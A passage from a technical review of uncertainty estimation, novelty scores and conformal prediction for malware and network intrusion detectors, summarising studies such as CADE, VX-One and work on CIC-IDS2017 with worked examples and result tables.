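Members of an ensemble usually learn from the same examples, labels and features. If the features do not record what makes an attack malicious, no member can detect it, and neither can another copy trained from a new random start. Mutual information measures disagreement among the particular models a developer trained, so it is a good guide to missing knowledge only if those models differ enough to disagree wherever the data are ambiguous.

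The earlier experiments suggest that models often agree even when they are wrong about new attacks. All ten versions of Kisielewicz and colleagues' web-attack detector labeled many of the withheld path traversal attacks harmless with high confidence, and Alalawi's random forest became badly calibrated on new traffic even though it averages many trees.

### Malware detection at very low false positive rates

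The 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues was, by their account, the first broad investigation of uncertainty in malware detection. They used two collections of Windows programs. EMBER2018 has 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, and the test files all first appeared after the training files. The other, from the security company Sophos, has 20 million files, including about 2.8 million benign and 1.4 million malicious ones for testing.

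The researchers tested three detectors on EMBER2018, each making 16 predictions per file. The first was a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and the second was a logistic regression on the presence of 94,225 short byte sequences. Both used dropout sampling. The third was an ensemble of 16 LightGBM models, each of which combines many small decision trees. On the Sophos files, the researchers used two ensembles of five, one of LightGBM models and one of neural networks. The models within each ensemble differed only in their random seeds.

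Before comparing the detectors, Nguyen and colleagues corrected a flaw in how earlier studies measured recall. Researchers had commonly plotted recall against false positive rate on the test files and read off the recall at the rate they wanted. This uses the test labels to choose the threshold, which no operator can do. Nguyen and colleagues instead chose thresholds on separate validation files, aiming for 90% of the permitted false positive rate to leave a margin, and then recorded the rate achieved on the test files. The earlier method could misstate recall by more than 30% in relative terms, and the error generally grew as the false positive rate fell.

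To compare detectors that miss their target by different amounts, they subtract a penalty from recall:

combined score = recall − max(achieved rate − target rate, 0) / target rate

The Sophos LightGBM ensemble was the detector mentioned earlier that reached 0.149% instead of 0.1%. It caught 52.6% of malware, but a penalty of 0.49 reduces its score to 0.03.

In the best-known result, an ensemble of neural networks raised recall to 0.80, from an expected 0.69 for a single network, at an achieved false positive rate of one in 100,000. Overall accuracy rose only from 98.56% to 98.81%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the benefit.

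However, nearly all of that gain came from averaging the predictions. Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding weighted uncertainty terms to each file's score:

adjusted score = average score + a × mutual information + b × expected entropy

They chose a and b on the validation files to maximise recall at the target false-positive rate. For the neural networks, with a target of one in 100,000, this raised recall from 0.802 to 0.805. Results at such a low rate are also unreliable. The threshold based on averaging alone produced 12 false positives among the 2.8 million benign files, and a detector exactly on target would have produced about 28. The same study recommends 100 for a reliable estimate.

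The uncertainty terms helped more when a detector exceeded its target false positive rate. A variant of the formula with exponential terms lowered the LightGBM ensemble's false positive rate from 0.149% to 0.097%, just within the 0.1% target, while recall rose slightly to 53.4%. On EMBER2018, the best adjustment lowered another LightGBM ensemble's rate from 0.155% to 0.138%, which was still too high.

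Misclassified files tended to have higher uncertainty than correctly classified ones, so analysts could use uncertainty to decide which files to examine first. The 363 test files from malware families absent from the EMBER2018 training data also tended to have higher uncertainty, at least with the byte-reading network and the LightGBM ensemble. The pattern mostly disappeared with logistic regression, probably because the predictions of different versions of such a simple model can't differ much.

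Such a tendency is a poor signal of new malware. If an uncertainty threshold flagged 80% of the 363 files and only 5% of the others, it would flag about 10,300 files, of which 290, or 3%, would belong to new families. Many of the rest might still be worth checking, since files with high uncertainty are also more likely to be misclassified.

### Android malware from elsewhere, from later and from attackers

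Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, tested how Android malware detectors behave when the data change. They built 24 detectors by combining each of four neural-network detectors with six ways of producing probabilities: the original output, temperature scaling, dropout sampling, variational inference, an ensemble with equal weights, and an ensemble with fitted weights. The last four methods used ten passes or members each.

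Li and colleagues first trained the detectors on one collection of apps and tested them on another that was 97% malware. Accuracy fell sharply. One detector, DeepDrebin, dropped from 99.3% on apps from its own collection to 64.0% on the new ones. An ensemble of ten copies did slightly worse, at 61.8%, but variational inference reached 82.7%. The original networks had an entropy of zero on many of the new apps, meaning they were completely certain. Dropout, variational inference and ensembles reduced this false certainty, and in many cases the detectors became more accurate when apps with high entropy were set aside.

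Change over time was harder to handle. When the detectors were trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2015 and 2016, ensembles improved three of the four for several months, but the advantage then faded. Nearly all the detectors continued to give low-entropy predictions for most apps even as errors increased. Li and colleagues conclude that their methods "cannot cope" effectively with this kind of shift, although they consider variational inference promising. Their more favourable summary, that uncertainty helps under dataset shift, therefore rests mainly on the results for apps from a different source.

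The methods failed against one deliberate attack. Li and colleagues altered 1,100 malicious apps to evade a separate network similar to DeepDrebin, then gave them to all 24 detectors. The accuracy of DeepDrebin and a second detector, MultimodalNN, fell to zero on these apps under all six methods. The ensembles had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.000. Since every app was malicious, the average stated probability of malware was practically zero. All ten members must have been almost certain that the apps were benign, so they could not have disagreed enough to signal a problem.

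An ensemble of ten copies of another detector, DeepDroid, did much better, recognising 90.6% of the altered apps. DeepDroid's features are sequences of program instructions, which the attack did not target. Combining detectors that examine different aspects of an app might expose an attack that ten copies of one detector would miss. An attacker who knew about both kinds of features could try to evade both, although Li and colleagues did not find an effective way to generate attacks against DeepDroid directly.

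### Network attacks left out of training

Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification*, studied traffic containing nine types of attack from a test network of internet-connected devices. They removed three, six or eight of the attack types from the training data and tested whether the removed types received higher uncertainty than familiar traffic. The figures below are AUCs for this test, so 0.5 is chance.

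| Attack types left out | Ordinary network | Bayesian network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The Bayesian network used variational inference, and the forest had 25 trees. Both beat the ordinary network in all three tests, but neither was best in every test. A correction based on each flow's distance from the training data raised the Bayesian network's AUC to between 0.91 and 0.94.

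These AUCs cover all thresholds, including impractical ones. Talpini and colleagues also report results for thresholds that wrongly mark up to 20% of familiar traffic as unknown, which they treat as the acceptable range. At 20%, a system with a million familiar events a day would produce 200,000 false alarms a day. The study's evidence that the uncertainty ranks traffic sensibly is stronger than its evidence that an operator could use it as an alarm.

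Uncertainty also helped in choosing which flows of familiar types to discard. Talpini and colleagues discarded more and more of the least certain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy kept rising for the Bayesian network and the forest, but eventually fell for the ordinary network because some of its most confident predictions were wrong. Their calibration figures are less helpful, because they call all the models well calibrated with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.8, which would be very poor by the usual definition.

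Mutual information can also help choose which flows to label, because it measures how much a flow's true label is expected to help identify the right version of the model. When Talpini and colleagues used it this way, the Bayesian network reached its full performance with about 11% of the training data. Choosing by total entropy was less efficient. With the random forest, choosing flows at random worked about as well as either measure.

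### Whether disagreement improves on a good probability

More recent work raises doubts about how much disagreement adds to a good probability, though it does not overturn these findings. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, combined a LightGBM model with ten neural networks and trained them on part of EMBER2018. They then compared measures for deciding which verdicts to accept. On test files from the same collection, a threshold on the calibrated probability accepted 96 of the detector's 1,496 errors. The best threshold on the ensemble's uncertainty accepted 233 of them, as well as fewer correct verdicts.

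The comparison was slightly uneven because the probability included LightGBM's predictions, while the uncertainty came only from the neural networks. The best uncertainty measure was predictive entropy, which for two labels depends only on the networks' average probability. Mutual information, which measures the networks' disagreement, let through even more errors.

The ensemble was more useful on packed programs, whose contents are compressed or encrypted. The combined detector's accuracy fell from 99.5% on ordinary files to 72.2% on packed ones. A conformal method, which compares each new case with past ones, accepted 22.8% of errors when it used a probability and 16% when it used the ensemble's uncertainty. Here too, Yumlembam and colleagues identify predictive and expected entropy, rather than mutual information, as the most effective measures.

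Results from outside security are more favourable to disagreement. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Everett and colleagues in which mutual information was far better than total uncertainty at identifying unfamiliar inputs. The difference may depend on the task, since recognising unfamiliar inputs differs from finding errors.

Research mostly supports training separate models instead of using dropout. *Beyond a Single Signal*, citing work by Durasov and colleagues, attributes the weaker results of dropout sampling to the high correlation between its predictions. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) adds that dropout often underestimates epistemic uncertainty and is sensitive to the share of units switched off. But ensembles do not always perform better, as Li and colleagues' results for DeepDrebin show.

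Some developers combine different kinds of model and directly report when the models disagree. *Deciding When Not to Decide* (2025) describes an intrusion detector made of a random forest, XGBoost and logistic regression. It was 97% accurate and marked more than 12,000 cases as highly indeterminate, many of which it had misclassified. Different algorithms may make different mistakes, but if they use the same features, they can all miss attacks that those features don't reveal.

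### The computing cost

An ensemble of ten models takes about ten times as much computing to train and run as one model, and ten times the storage. Dropout sampling needs only one trained network, but each extra prediction requires another pass. If one pass takes a hundredth of a second, a single processor can screen a million events with one model in under three hours. An ensemble of five would take about 14 hours, and an ensemble of ten would take about 28, too long to keep up with a million events a day. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of two-class models, used 200 passes per input, which would take 23 days for the same million events.

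Hundreds of passes are probably unnecessary, since *Calibrated and uncertain?* found no significant difference between 50, 200 and 500. Nguyen and colleagues also cite evidence that ensembles gain little beyond five members. Even so, *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) describes the computation needed to apply such methods to raw program files as massive. Random forests need little extra computation because they already compute a prediction for every tree.

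Yumlembam and colleagues also tested PriorNet, a single network trained to imitate the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Training it requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, so the researchers generated some by altering known files. PriorNet required less computation than the ensemble but was less reliable. On EMBER2018, its best uncertainty measure accepted 22% of the errors, compared with 16% for the ensemble.

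An operator could also save computation by running the full ensemble only on events that a first model scores as borderline. But if the first model scores a disguised attack as clearly harmless, the other models would never check it, even if some of them could have detected it.

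## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

The members of an ensemble may all agree on a wrong answer, so researchers have also tried to measure unfamiliarity more directly. Their novelty scores, also called out-of-distribution scores, rise as an event looks less like the training data.

To turn the score into a warning, a developer calculates it for familiar events held out from training and picks a threshold that few of them exceed. A threshold at the 95th percentile produces warnings for 5% of familiar events, or about 50,000 a day in the running example of a million events a day. Choosing the threshold requires no examples of new attacks, so the developer knows how many familiar events will trigger a warning but not how many new attacks will. The 5% rate holds only while familiar traffic stays the same.

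Some developers run the novelty score alongside a classifier trained on benign events and known attacks, so that a high score means the event fits none of the known classes. Others train on benign events alone and treat anything unfamiliar as an attack, which makes the novelty score the detector's score.

### Four ways to build the score

The simplest novelty score uses the classifier's largest class probability. If that probability is low, the event may belong to none of the classes. However, a neural network calculates these probabilities by exponentiating its raw outputs and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between outputs. Raw outputs of 9, 4 and 4 give the first class a probability of 0.987, and so do outputs of 1, −4 and −4, even if the lower numbers reflect a poor match with all three classes. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021),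 in *CADE*, object that the probability measures whether an event fits class A better than class B, which is misleading when it belongs to neither.

Distance scores measure how far an event lies from the centre of each class. Distances mean little when events have thousands of features, so a network first converts each event into a short list of numbers, called a learned representation, in which events of the same class lie close together.

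Reconstruction scores use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an event x and then tries to rebuild it as x̂. The score is the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖², which should be larger for events unlike the training data. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues point out in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) that some attacks are easy to rebuild, so a threshold low enough to catch them also flags a lot of benign traffic.

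Density scores estimate how probable an event's features are under the training data. One method, the normalising flow, learns a reversible function that turns the representation z of each training event into a point u from a standard bell-shaped distribution. The density of z then follows from

log p(z) = log p(u) + log |det(∂u/∂z)|

where the last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around z. A low density triggers the warning.

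### CADE's distance score

CADE is the best-known distance method in security. It trains an autoencoder with an additional penalty on pairs of examples. If two examples lie a distance d apart in the learned representation, the penalty is

d² for two examples of the same class

max(0, m − d)² for two examples of different classes

The penalty pulls members of a class together and pushes different classes apart until they are at least m apart. CADE then finds the centre of each class and the median distance of its training examples from that centre. It also calculates the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much those distances vary:

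MAD = b × median of |distance − median distance|

The constant b is usually 1.4826, which makes the MAD match the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. For a new event, CADE calculates

class score = |distance to the class centre − median distance| / MAD

for every class and takes the smallest result as the novelty score. A score above 3.5 triggers a warning.

Suppose there are two malware families with five training files each.

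| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances of the training files | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 |
| Median distance | 1.0 | 4 |
| MAD | 0.148 | 1.483 |
| Distance of the new file | 2.0 | 10 |
| Class score | 1.0 / 0.148 = 6.7 | 6 / 1.483 = 4.0 |

The novelty score is 4.0, so CADE flags the file. If the file were 9 from B's centre, its score would be 3.4 and it would pass. The file is much closer to A's centre than to B's, but A's members are tightly packed, so it would be a more unusual member of A than of B. Because the formula uses medians, a single odd training file, such as the one at 1.6, doesn't loosen the limit for the whole family. Oddly, a file exactly at A's centre would score 6.7 for A, because the formula also counts being unusually close as a deviation.

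CADE recognised classes absent from training with an average F1 of at least 0.96 on Android malware and a 2018 collection of network traffic. F1 combines precision and recall, and its best value is 1. In a test with a security company, Yang and colleagues trained CADE on 10 families of Windows malware, and its F1 was 0.95 with 160 unseen families. These figures measure how well CADE recognises new classes, and the researchers treated change within a known class as a secondary concern. CADE's performance on files tested in time order is discussed later, under abstention.

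A single centre is a poor fit for a family with several variants. In *FARM*, Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026) therefore split each family into clusters, discard isolated files, and set each cluster's limit at its most distant remaining member. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) reports that a threshold based on such clusters did better overall than CADE on families withheld from training.

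### Withholding an attack family

Researchers cannot collect attacks that do not exist yet, so they simulate new ones by withholding one attack family at a time from training, as Alalawi and Kisielewicz and colleagues did in their calibration experiments. They then reset the detector's threshold and count how many of the withheld attacks it flags.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, applied the test to a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, five days of labelled traffic from a test network. With thresholds set to allow a 1% false positive rate, all four classifiers caught at least 99.9% of known attacks. But their average recall on attack families withheld from training was 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost, and 25.8% and 22.8% for two neural networks.

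Detectors trained on benign traffic alone did worse. An autoencoder caught 4.6% of the withheld attacks. An isolation forest, which scores events by how easily random splits separate them from the rest, caught 10.5%. Their AUCs were still 0.90 and 0.88, because the attacks looked odder than most benign traffic. But to be caught at a 1% false positive rate, an attack must look odder than 99% of benign traffic, which includes many odd but harmless flows. Rejecting flows whose largest predicted probability was low raised XGBoost's average to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's to 67.0%.

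The results also depended on chance. With the same settings but different random samples, the random forest caught 81% to 85% of withheld port scans (probes for open network services on a machine) in two runs and 23% to 26% in three. An operator who trains a detector only once cannot tell which of these outcomes they got.

Some withheld attack families resemble attacks that remained in the training data. Every classifier caught all the distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target from many machines, probably because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks. The test also leaves the benign traffic unchanged, so it does not show how many warnings a new application or a different network would cause. The withheld attackers do not try to evade the specific detector being tested.

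Testing a detector on slightly altered copies of known attacks is no substitute for testing it on an attack family withheld from training. Zaro's classifiers still caught at least 90.9% of attacks after the strongest realistic alterations. On a second collection, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, three of the classifiers caught 83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5% of withheld attacks, so withheld attacks were again harder to detect, though how much harder varied.

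### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Detectors often judge unfamiliar inputs correctly, as with the new malware families in EMBER2024, and they can be wrong about familiar ones.

| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Ordinary traffic passed | Attack resembling normal traffic passed |
| Unfamiliar input | New benign software passed | New kind of attack passed |

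Suppose a company's new accounting software produces 10,000 unfamiliar flows in a day, and the detector correctly passes them all. On the same day, it misses 100 attack flows, of which 50 are unfamiliar and 50 look like normal traffic. A perfect novelty test would flag all 10,050 unfamiliar flows, but the detector was wrong about only 50 of them, or 0.5%. The test would not flag the 50 missed attacks that look like normal traffic.

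The novelty warnings may still be worth having, since the 50 unfamiliar attacks would have gone unnoticed without them, but an analyst would have to review 200 warnings for each attack found.

### General methods applied to network traffic

Most novelty scores come from image recognition, where a picture of a new kind of object usually looks different from the training pictures. Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, tested whether six of these scores also work on network traffic. They trained a neural network on benign traffic and three types of attack from the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, then measured how often each score flagged the dataset's other attack types. They repeated this with three different training sets. At the thresholds they used, each score also flagged about 5% of familiar traffic.

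| Technique | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 33.9% | 65.1% | 61.3% |
| Dropout sampling | 48.1% | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| ODIN | 20.6% | 51.4% | 58.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.7% | 32.3% | 33.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.9% | 59.5% | 64.8% |
| Simplified silhouette | 9.5% | 25.4% | 17.9% |

ODIN slightly changes each input to make the model more confident in its predicted class, then checks the largest probability. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from a class centre, allowing for how widely the class spreads in each direction. Corsini and Yang made a similar change to the inputs for this method. Both methods did worse than the largest probability alone, even though they had been tuned with some examples of unfamiliar attacks. Corsini and Yang suspect that these changes suit pixels, which have a fixed range, better than packet counts and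 durations, which do not.

The nearest-neighbour method, which uses the distance to the 25th closest training flow of the predicted class, was the most consistent. Its advantage was largest for attacks that the network misclassified with high confidence. With the first training set, it flagged 97.0% of botnet flows, while the largest-probability method flagged none. Training the network to pack each class tightly around its centre improved the Mahalanobis and silhouette methods with all three training sets, but made the nearest-neighbour method worse with two of them.

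Combining techniques raised detection but also rejected more benign traffic. Corsini and Yang flagged a flow if any of twelve combinations of technique and training method flagged it. This caught 93.3% to 99.1% of unfamiliar attacks from two networks, but rejected up to 36% of familiar benign traffic. Using a selection of three combinations caught 92.3% to 96.7% and roughly halved the rejections, but at a million benign events a day, an 18% rejection rate would still mean 180,000 rejections daily.

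The detectors appeared to do best on attacks from the second network, recorded a year earlier in CIC-IDS2017, but largely because they were recognising a different network. They also rejected over 70% of its benign traffic. Corsini and Yang left infiltration attacks out of the evaluation because neither the classifier nor the novelty scores handled them well with the features used. They give infiltration as an example of an attack that resembles familiar traffic. Leaving it out makes the overall results look somewhat better.

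### Methods designed for unseen attacks

Later researchers have changed the training instead of adding a score afterwards. Wilkie and colleagues train a network to place benign flows in one direction in its learned representation and known attacks in the opposite direction. The network models only benign traffic, because the attacks do not have to form clusters. The score is the negative cosine similarity between a flow's representation z and the average benign direction μ, −(z · μ).

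They withheld two attack types from Lycos2017, a reprocessed version of CIC-IDS2017, and report an average AUC of 0.9966, against 0.9357 for the best alternative. Their method caught 95% of the withheld attacks at a false positive rate of 0.5%, compared with 11.9%. One withheld type, SQL injection, was barely new to the detector, because other web attacks remained in training and an ordinary neural network already reached an AUC of 0.9958 on it. On the other, Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software, the ordinary network scored 0.072, meaning it rated the attacks as less unfamiliar than almost all benign traffic, while one of the autoencoders reached 0.9998. The new method was the only one to do well on both types, but CIC-IDS2017 contains only 11 Heartbleed flows.

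*Latent Sculpting for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Thapa Chhetri, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) combines distance and density. Its training method packs benign traffic into a tight cluster and pushes known attacks outside it. Distance alone caught none of the botnet traffic withheld from training and at most 3% of the infiltration traffic, which contradicts the paper's claim that new attacks cannot blend into the benign cluster. Adding a normalising flow to estimate density raised recall to between 41% and 65% for botnets and between 44% and 97% for infiltration, depending on the random seed. The dataset, CIC-IDS2017, has only 36 infiltration network flows, so 44% and 97% correspond to 16 and 35 of them.

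Average recall on the withheld attacks was 90%, but the system also flagged 18% of benign traffic. At those rates, the running example would have 90 real attacks among about 180,000 alerts. The reported precision of 83% comes from a test set that was half attacks.

Benign traffic changes too, and *ACORN-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) is unusual in testing for this. In a preliminary experiment, four novelty detectors trained only once got worse as the researchers changed the normal traffic in CIC-IDS2017. The researchers' own system keeps retraining on a small set of trusted benign traffic and a large unlabelled stream. It compresses its learned representation and uses the reconstruction error as the score. The threshold is two standard deviations above the benign average, which 2.3% of benign events would exceed if the errors followed a bell curve.

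Its F1 on attack types that had not yet appeared averaged 0.53 across five datasets, ranging from 0.30 on CIC-IDS2017 to 0.73 on UNSW-NB15. When normal traffic changed as well, the average was 0.57. SLAD, a novelty detector retrained on the same benign data, scored 0.59, and simple compression without a neural network scored 0.56. The more elaborate system outperformed these two methods mainly on attack types that had already appeared in its unlabelled stream.

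### VX-One on withheld attacks

*VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a detector's different outputs react to new attacks. VX-One is a small neural network that examines one network flow or file at a time. It produces the probability of an attack, a choice among attack families and a severity rating. On network traffic, it outputs "unknown" when its largest class probability is below 0.5.

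Santillana withheld nine attack families from UNSW-NB15 and seven from CIC-IDS2017, one at a time. The table omits two CIC-IDS2017 families that had only one and five test flows. The AUC is calculated from the attack probability, and the last column is the share of withheld attacks that VX-One classified as unknown.

| Dataset | Withheld family | AUC | Called unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Analysis | 0.999 | 92.3% |
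| UNSW-NB15 | Backdoor | 0.999 | 63.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Generic | 0.996 | 50.0% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Denial of service | 0.994 | 2.8% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Worms | 0.987 | 22.7% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Shellcode | 0.969 | 41.8% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Exploitation | 0.955 | 8.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Reconnaissance | 0.952 | 28.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Fuzzing | 0.852 | 28.4% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Web attacks | 0.979 | 0% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Brute force | 0.967 | 0.05% |
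| CIC-IDS2017 | Denial of service | 0.852 | 0% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Botnet | 0.750 | 0% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Reconnaissance | 0.426 | 0% |

On UNSW-NB15, VX-One ranked most of the withheld attacks well, about as well as an ordinary neural network did. But it could recognise an attack without labelling its type unknown. Denial-of-service attacks had an AUC of 0.994, yet VX-One labelled only 2.8% of them unknown.

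On CIC-IDS2017, VX-One's AUC of 0.426 for reconnaissance is below chance, so it typically scored the withheld port scans as less suspicious than benign traffic. Santillana calls this failure structural, because a single flow from a port scan looks like an ordinary connection and only a series of them reveals the scan. This can't be the whole explanation, because XGBoost reached 0.830 with the same features, and VX-One reached 0.991 when its training included examples of port scans. The features contained useful information, but VX-One had not learned to use it by training on the other attacks.

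Santillana then varied the threshold for answering "unknown". On UNSW-NB15, with a threshold of 0.5, VX-One marked an average of 37.5% of withheld attacks as unknown and mislabelled 55.0% as another attack. Raising the threshold to 0.99 changed these figures to 97.3% and 0.7%. On CIC-IDS2017, VX-One marked only 17.8% as unknown even at 0.99. It labelled most of the rest as normal, and for five of the seven families the median largest probability was at least 0.999. An operator who copied the threshold from the first dataset would therefore get few warnings on the second. The sweep covers only the withheld attacks, so it does not show how much familiar traffic VX-One would also mark as unknown at 0.99.

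Once examples of the new attack family were available, Santillana retrained VX-One to spread its probabilities evenly over the known families when given one. On UNSW-NB15, the average share of new attacks marked unknown rose from 37.5% to 87.9%. Using random noise instead of real examples brought no improvement. On CIC-IDS2017, the share stayed at zero, although the average AUC rose from 0.783 to 0.969.

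### VX-One on a new day's traffic

In another test, Santillana trained on the earlier days of CIC-IDS2017 and tested on later traffic. The later traffic contained a flood of denial-of-service attacks, then port scans, which were absent from training. VX-One's AUC averaged 0.734 over three runs, against 0.639 for XGBoost. Calibration became much worse for every supervised method, with expected calibration errors (ECE) between 0.39 and 0.45. Santillana summarises the change as a rise from 0.04 to 0.40. Splitting the same data at random instead of by day gave an error of at most 0.001.

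Recalibration on labels from the denial-of-service period barely helped with the port scans, lowering the Brier score from 0.539 to 0.504. Assigning every flow in the port-scan period a 55.5% probability of being an attack, which was the true share of attacks, would have scored 0.247. Methods that estimate this share from unlabelled outputs gave 4% or less. Like the base-rate correction described earlier, they are unreliable when a new kind of attack appears.

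### The price of answering "unknown"

For malware, VX-One could learn "unknown" as a separate class because the EMBER2024 training data include 2.19 million files without a known family. This worked well when the Wacatac family changed form. VX-One correctly classified only 12.9% of the later Wacatac files, but it labelled 85% of them unknown instead of assigning them to the wrong family.

Removing the option to answer "unknown" raised macro-F1, the average F1 over all families with equal weight, by 11.2 points, from 0.755 to 0.867. Santillana presents this difference as the sacrifice required for honesty. The measure exaggerates that sacrifice, however, because it leaves out files whose true family is unknown. On the remaining files, "unknown" always counts as a mistake, so the option could lose points but never earn any. A team that chose its detector by macro-F1 would therefore remove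 the "unknown" answer, which was the only sign that Wacatac had changed.

A model that is offered an "unknown" option may rarely choose it. Santillana also tested Jev, the commercial decision model that Kisielewicz and colleagues had tried on web requests. On 2,021 flows from UNSW-NB15, Jev's AUC was 0.568, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Jev was given an "unknown" option, it chose that option for 0.35% of the flows, and its AUC fell to 0.476.

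### Faults in the benchmarks

Nearly all the network experiments on unseen attacks use CIC-IDS2017 or its 2018 successor, so faults in those datasets affect much of the evidence. Zaro reports that Engelen and colleagues documented systematic errors in how the original 2017 release grouped packets into flows and labelled them, and that Lanvin and colleagues showed these errors substantially change measured performance.

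Even in the corrected release, Zaro removed 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows, or 18%, nearly all of them exact duplicates. If copies of a flow appear in both the training and the test data, a detector can score well by memorising them. Zaro also followed the curators' advice to relabel attacks marked "attempted" as benign, so the correct label for a flow can depend on how "attack" is defined.

Labelling errors can also make known attacks look new. Santillana fixed garbled characters in the names of web attacks and a "Backdoor" class that appeared in both singular and plural. Without these fixes, the software would have labelled known attacks "unknown", and a detector would have scored lower for naming them correctly.

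The cleaning can greatly reduce the number of port scans. Corsini and Yang tested on about 159,000 from the 2017 collection, while Zaro's cleaned version has 7,695. Santillana kept all 2.83 million flows of a version with corrected labels, so VX-One's below-chance result on 23,840 port scans may reflect a much smaller number of patterns repeated many times.

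## Comparing a new case with past cases: conformal methods

A novelty score is of little use without a threshold for what counts as too high. Conformal methods replace the raw score with a rank by comparing the new event with labelled past events and counting how many were at least as unusual. Vovk and colleagues set out the theory in a 2005 book. The methods work with any detector, and they come with a mathematical guarantee as long as the new events resemble the old ones in a precise sense. In security they often don't, so much of the research is about how useful the ranks are when the guarantee doesn't hold.

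### From a score to a set of labels

Conformal methods start with a nonconformity score, which measures how different a new example is from earlier examples of a class. The score could be the example's distance from the centre of the class, the share of a random forest's trees that vote for another class, or one minus the probability that a neural network gives to the class. The developer also calculates the score for each example in a labelled reference set that the detector did not train on. The conformal p-value is the share of reference examples whose scores are at least as high as the new example's.

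Suppose the developer has 20 reference malware files, and only one of them is at least as unusual as a new file. The p-value for "malware" is 1/20, or 0.05. To get an exact guarantee, the developer must also count the new file itself:

p = (1 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.095

The developer then repeats the comparison with 20 benign files. If eight of them are at least as unusual as the new file, the p-value for "benign" is 9/21, or 0.43.

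Finally, the developer chooses an error level, ε. The label set contains every label whose p-value is above ε.

| Error level | Label set for the new file |
|---|---|
| 5% | malware, benign |
| 10% | benign |
| 50% | empty |

A set with one label works like an ordinary verdict. A set with both labels means the comparison could not rule out either, and an empty set means the file is too unusual to fit either class.

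### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is

P(the label set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − ε

Conformal methods require exchangeability, which means that the reference examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Examples drawn independently from a source that never changes meet this requirement. Under exchangeability, a new malware file is equally likely to take any of the 21 places when it is ranked by unusualness with the 20 reference malware files. It has a 2/21 chance of ranking in the top two, so dropping the "malware" label whenever the p-value is 2/21 (about 0.095) or less wrongly drops it for about 9.5% of malware files.

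That argument doesn't depend on the quality of the detector. The guarantee would hold even if a developer used random numbers as scores, but at an error level of 10%, the set would then include each label about 90% of the time regardless of the file.

A p-value of 0.095 for malware means that about 9.5% of malware looks at least this unusual. It is not the probability of an error, which also depends on how many benign files get a p-value this low and how common malware is. If half of benign files get one this low, and malware and benign files are equally common, about 16% of the files with such a p-value are malware. In the running example, with 100 attacks among a million events, about 10 attacks and 500,000 benign events would have a p-value this low, so the chance of an attack is roughly 1 in 50,000. The guarantee is an average over many events, so it doesn't apply to individual files,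 and a file with an empty label set, for example, is certain to be an error.

Label-set coverage can fall sharply when the data change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied prediction tasks around the COVID-19 pandemic, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage ranged from 84% to 99.9% on validation data, but from 12% to 100% on later data. Statistical tests detected a shift in every task but could not distinguish the tasks where coverage had collapsed from those where it had held up.

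### When attacks are rare

The example above tested the label "malware" by comparing the new file with malware, and the label "benign" by comparing it with benign files. The standard method, split conformal prediction, instead pools all the reference examples, scores each against its true label, and sets a single threshold for all labels. Its guarantee therefore holds only on average across classes, which makes it almost useless for rare attacks.

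If 100 of a million events are attacks and the coverage target is 99%, the label sets may omit the true label for 10,000 events. A system that labeled every event "benign" would exceed the target, with 99.99% coverage, and miss every attack.

Less extreme versions of this occur in practice. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) aimed for 95% coverage on network traffic and came close overall. But coverage for some rare attack types was only 48% to 60%, and a larger reference set did not help.

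The remedy is class-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each class, as in the 20-file example. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), the guarantee then holds for each class if the examples within that class are exchangeable. It still holds when the base rate changes, because each threshold depends on only one class. In Li's experiments, class-conditional calibration raised the lowest coverage of any class from 48% to 98% on one dataset and from 60% to 94% on another, though the label sets on the first dataset became larger.

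Class-conditional calibration needs enough examples of each class. With n reference attacks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). If that is above ε, the method can never rule out an attack, and every event keeps the "attack" label. The minimum is therefore

n = 1/ε − 1

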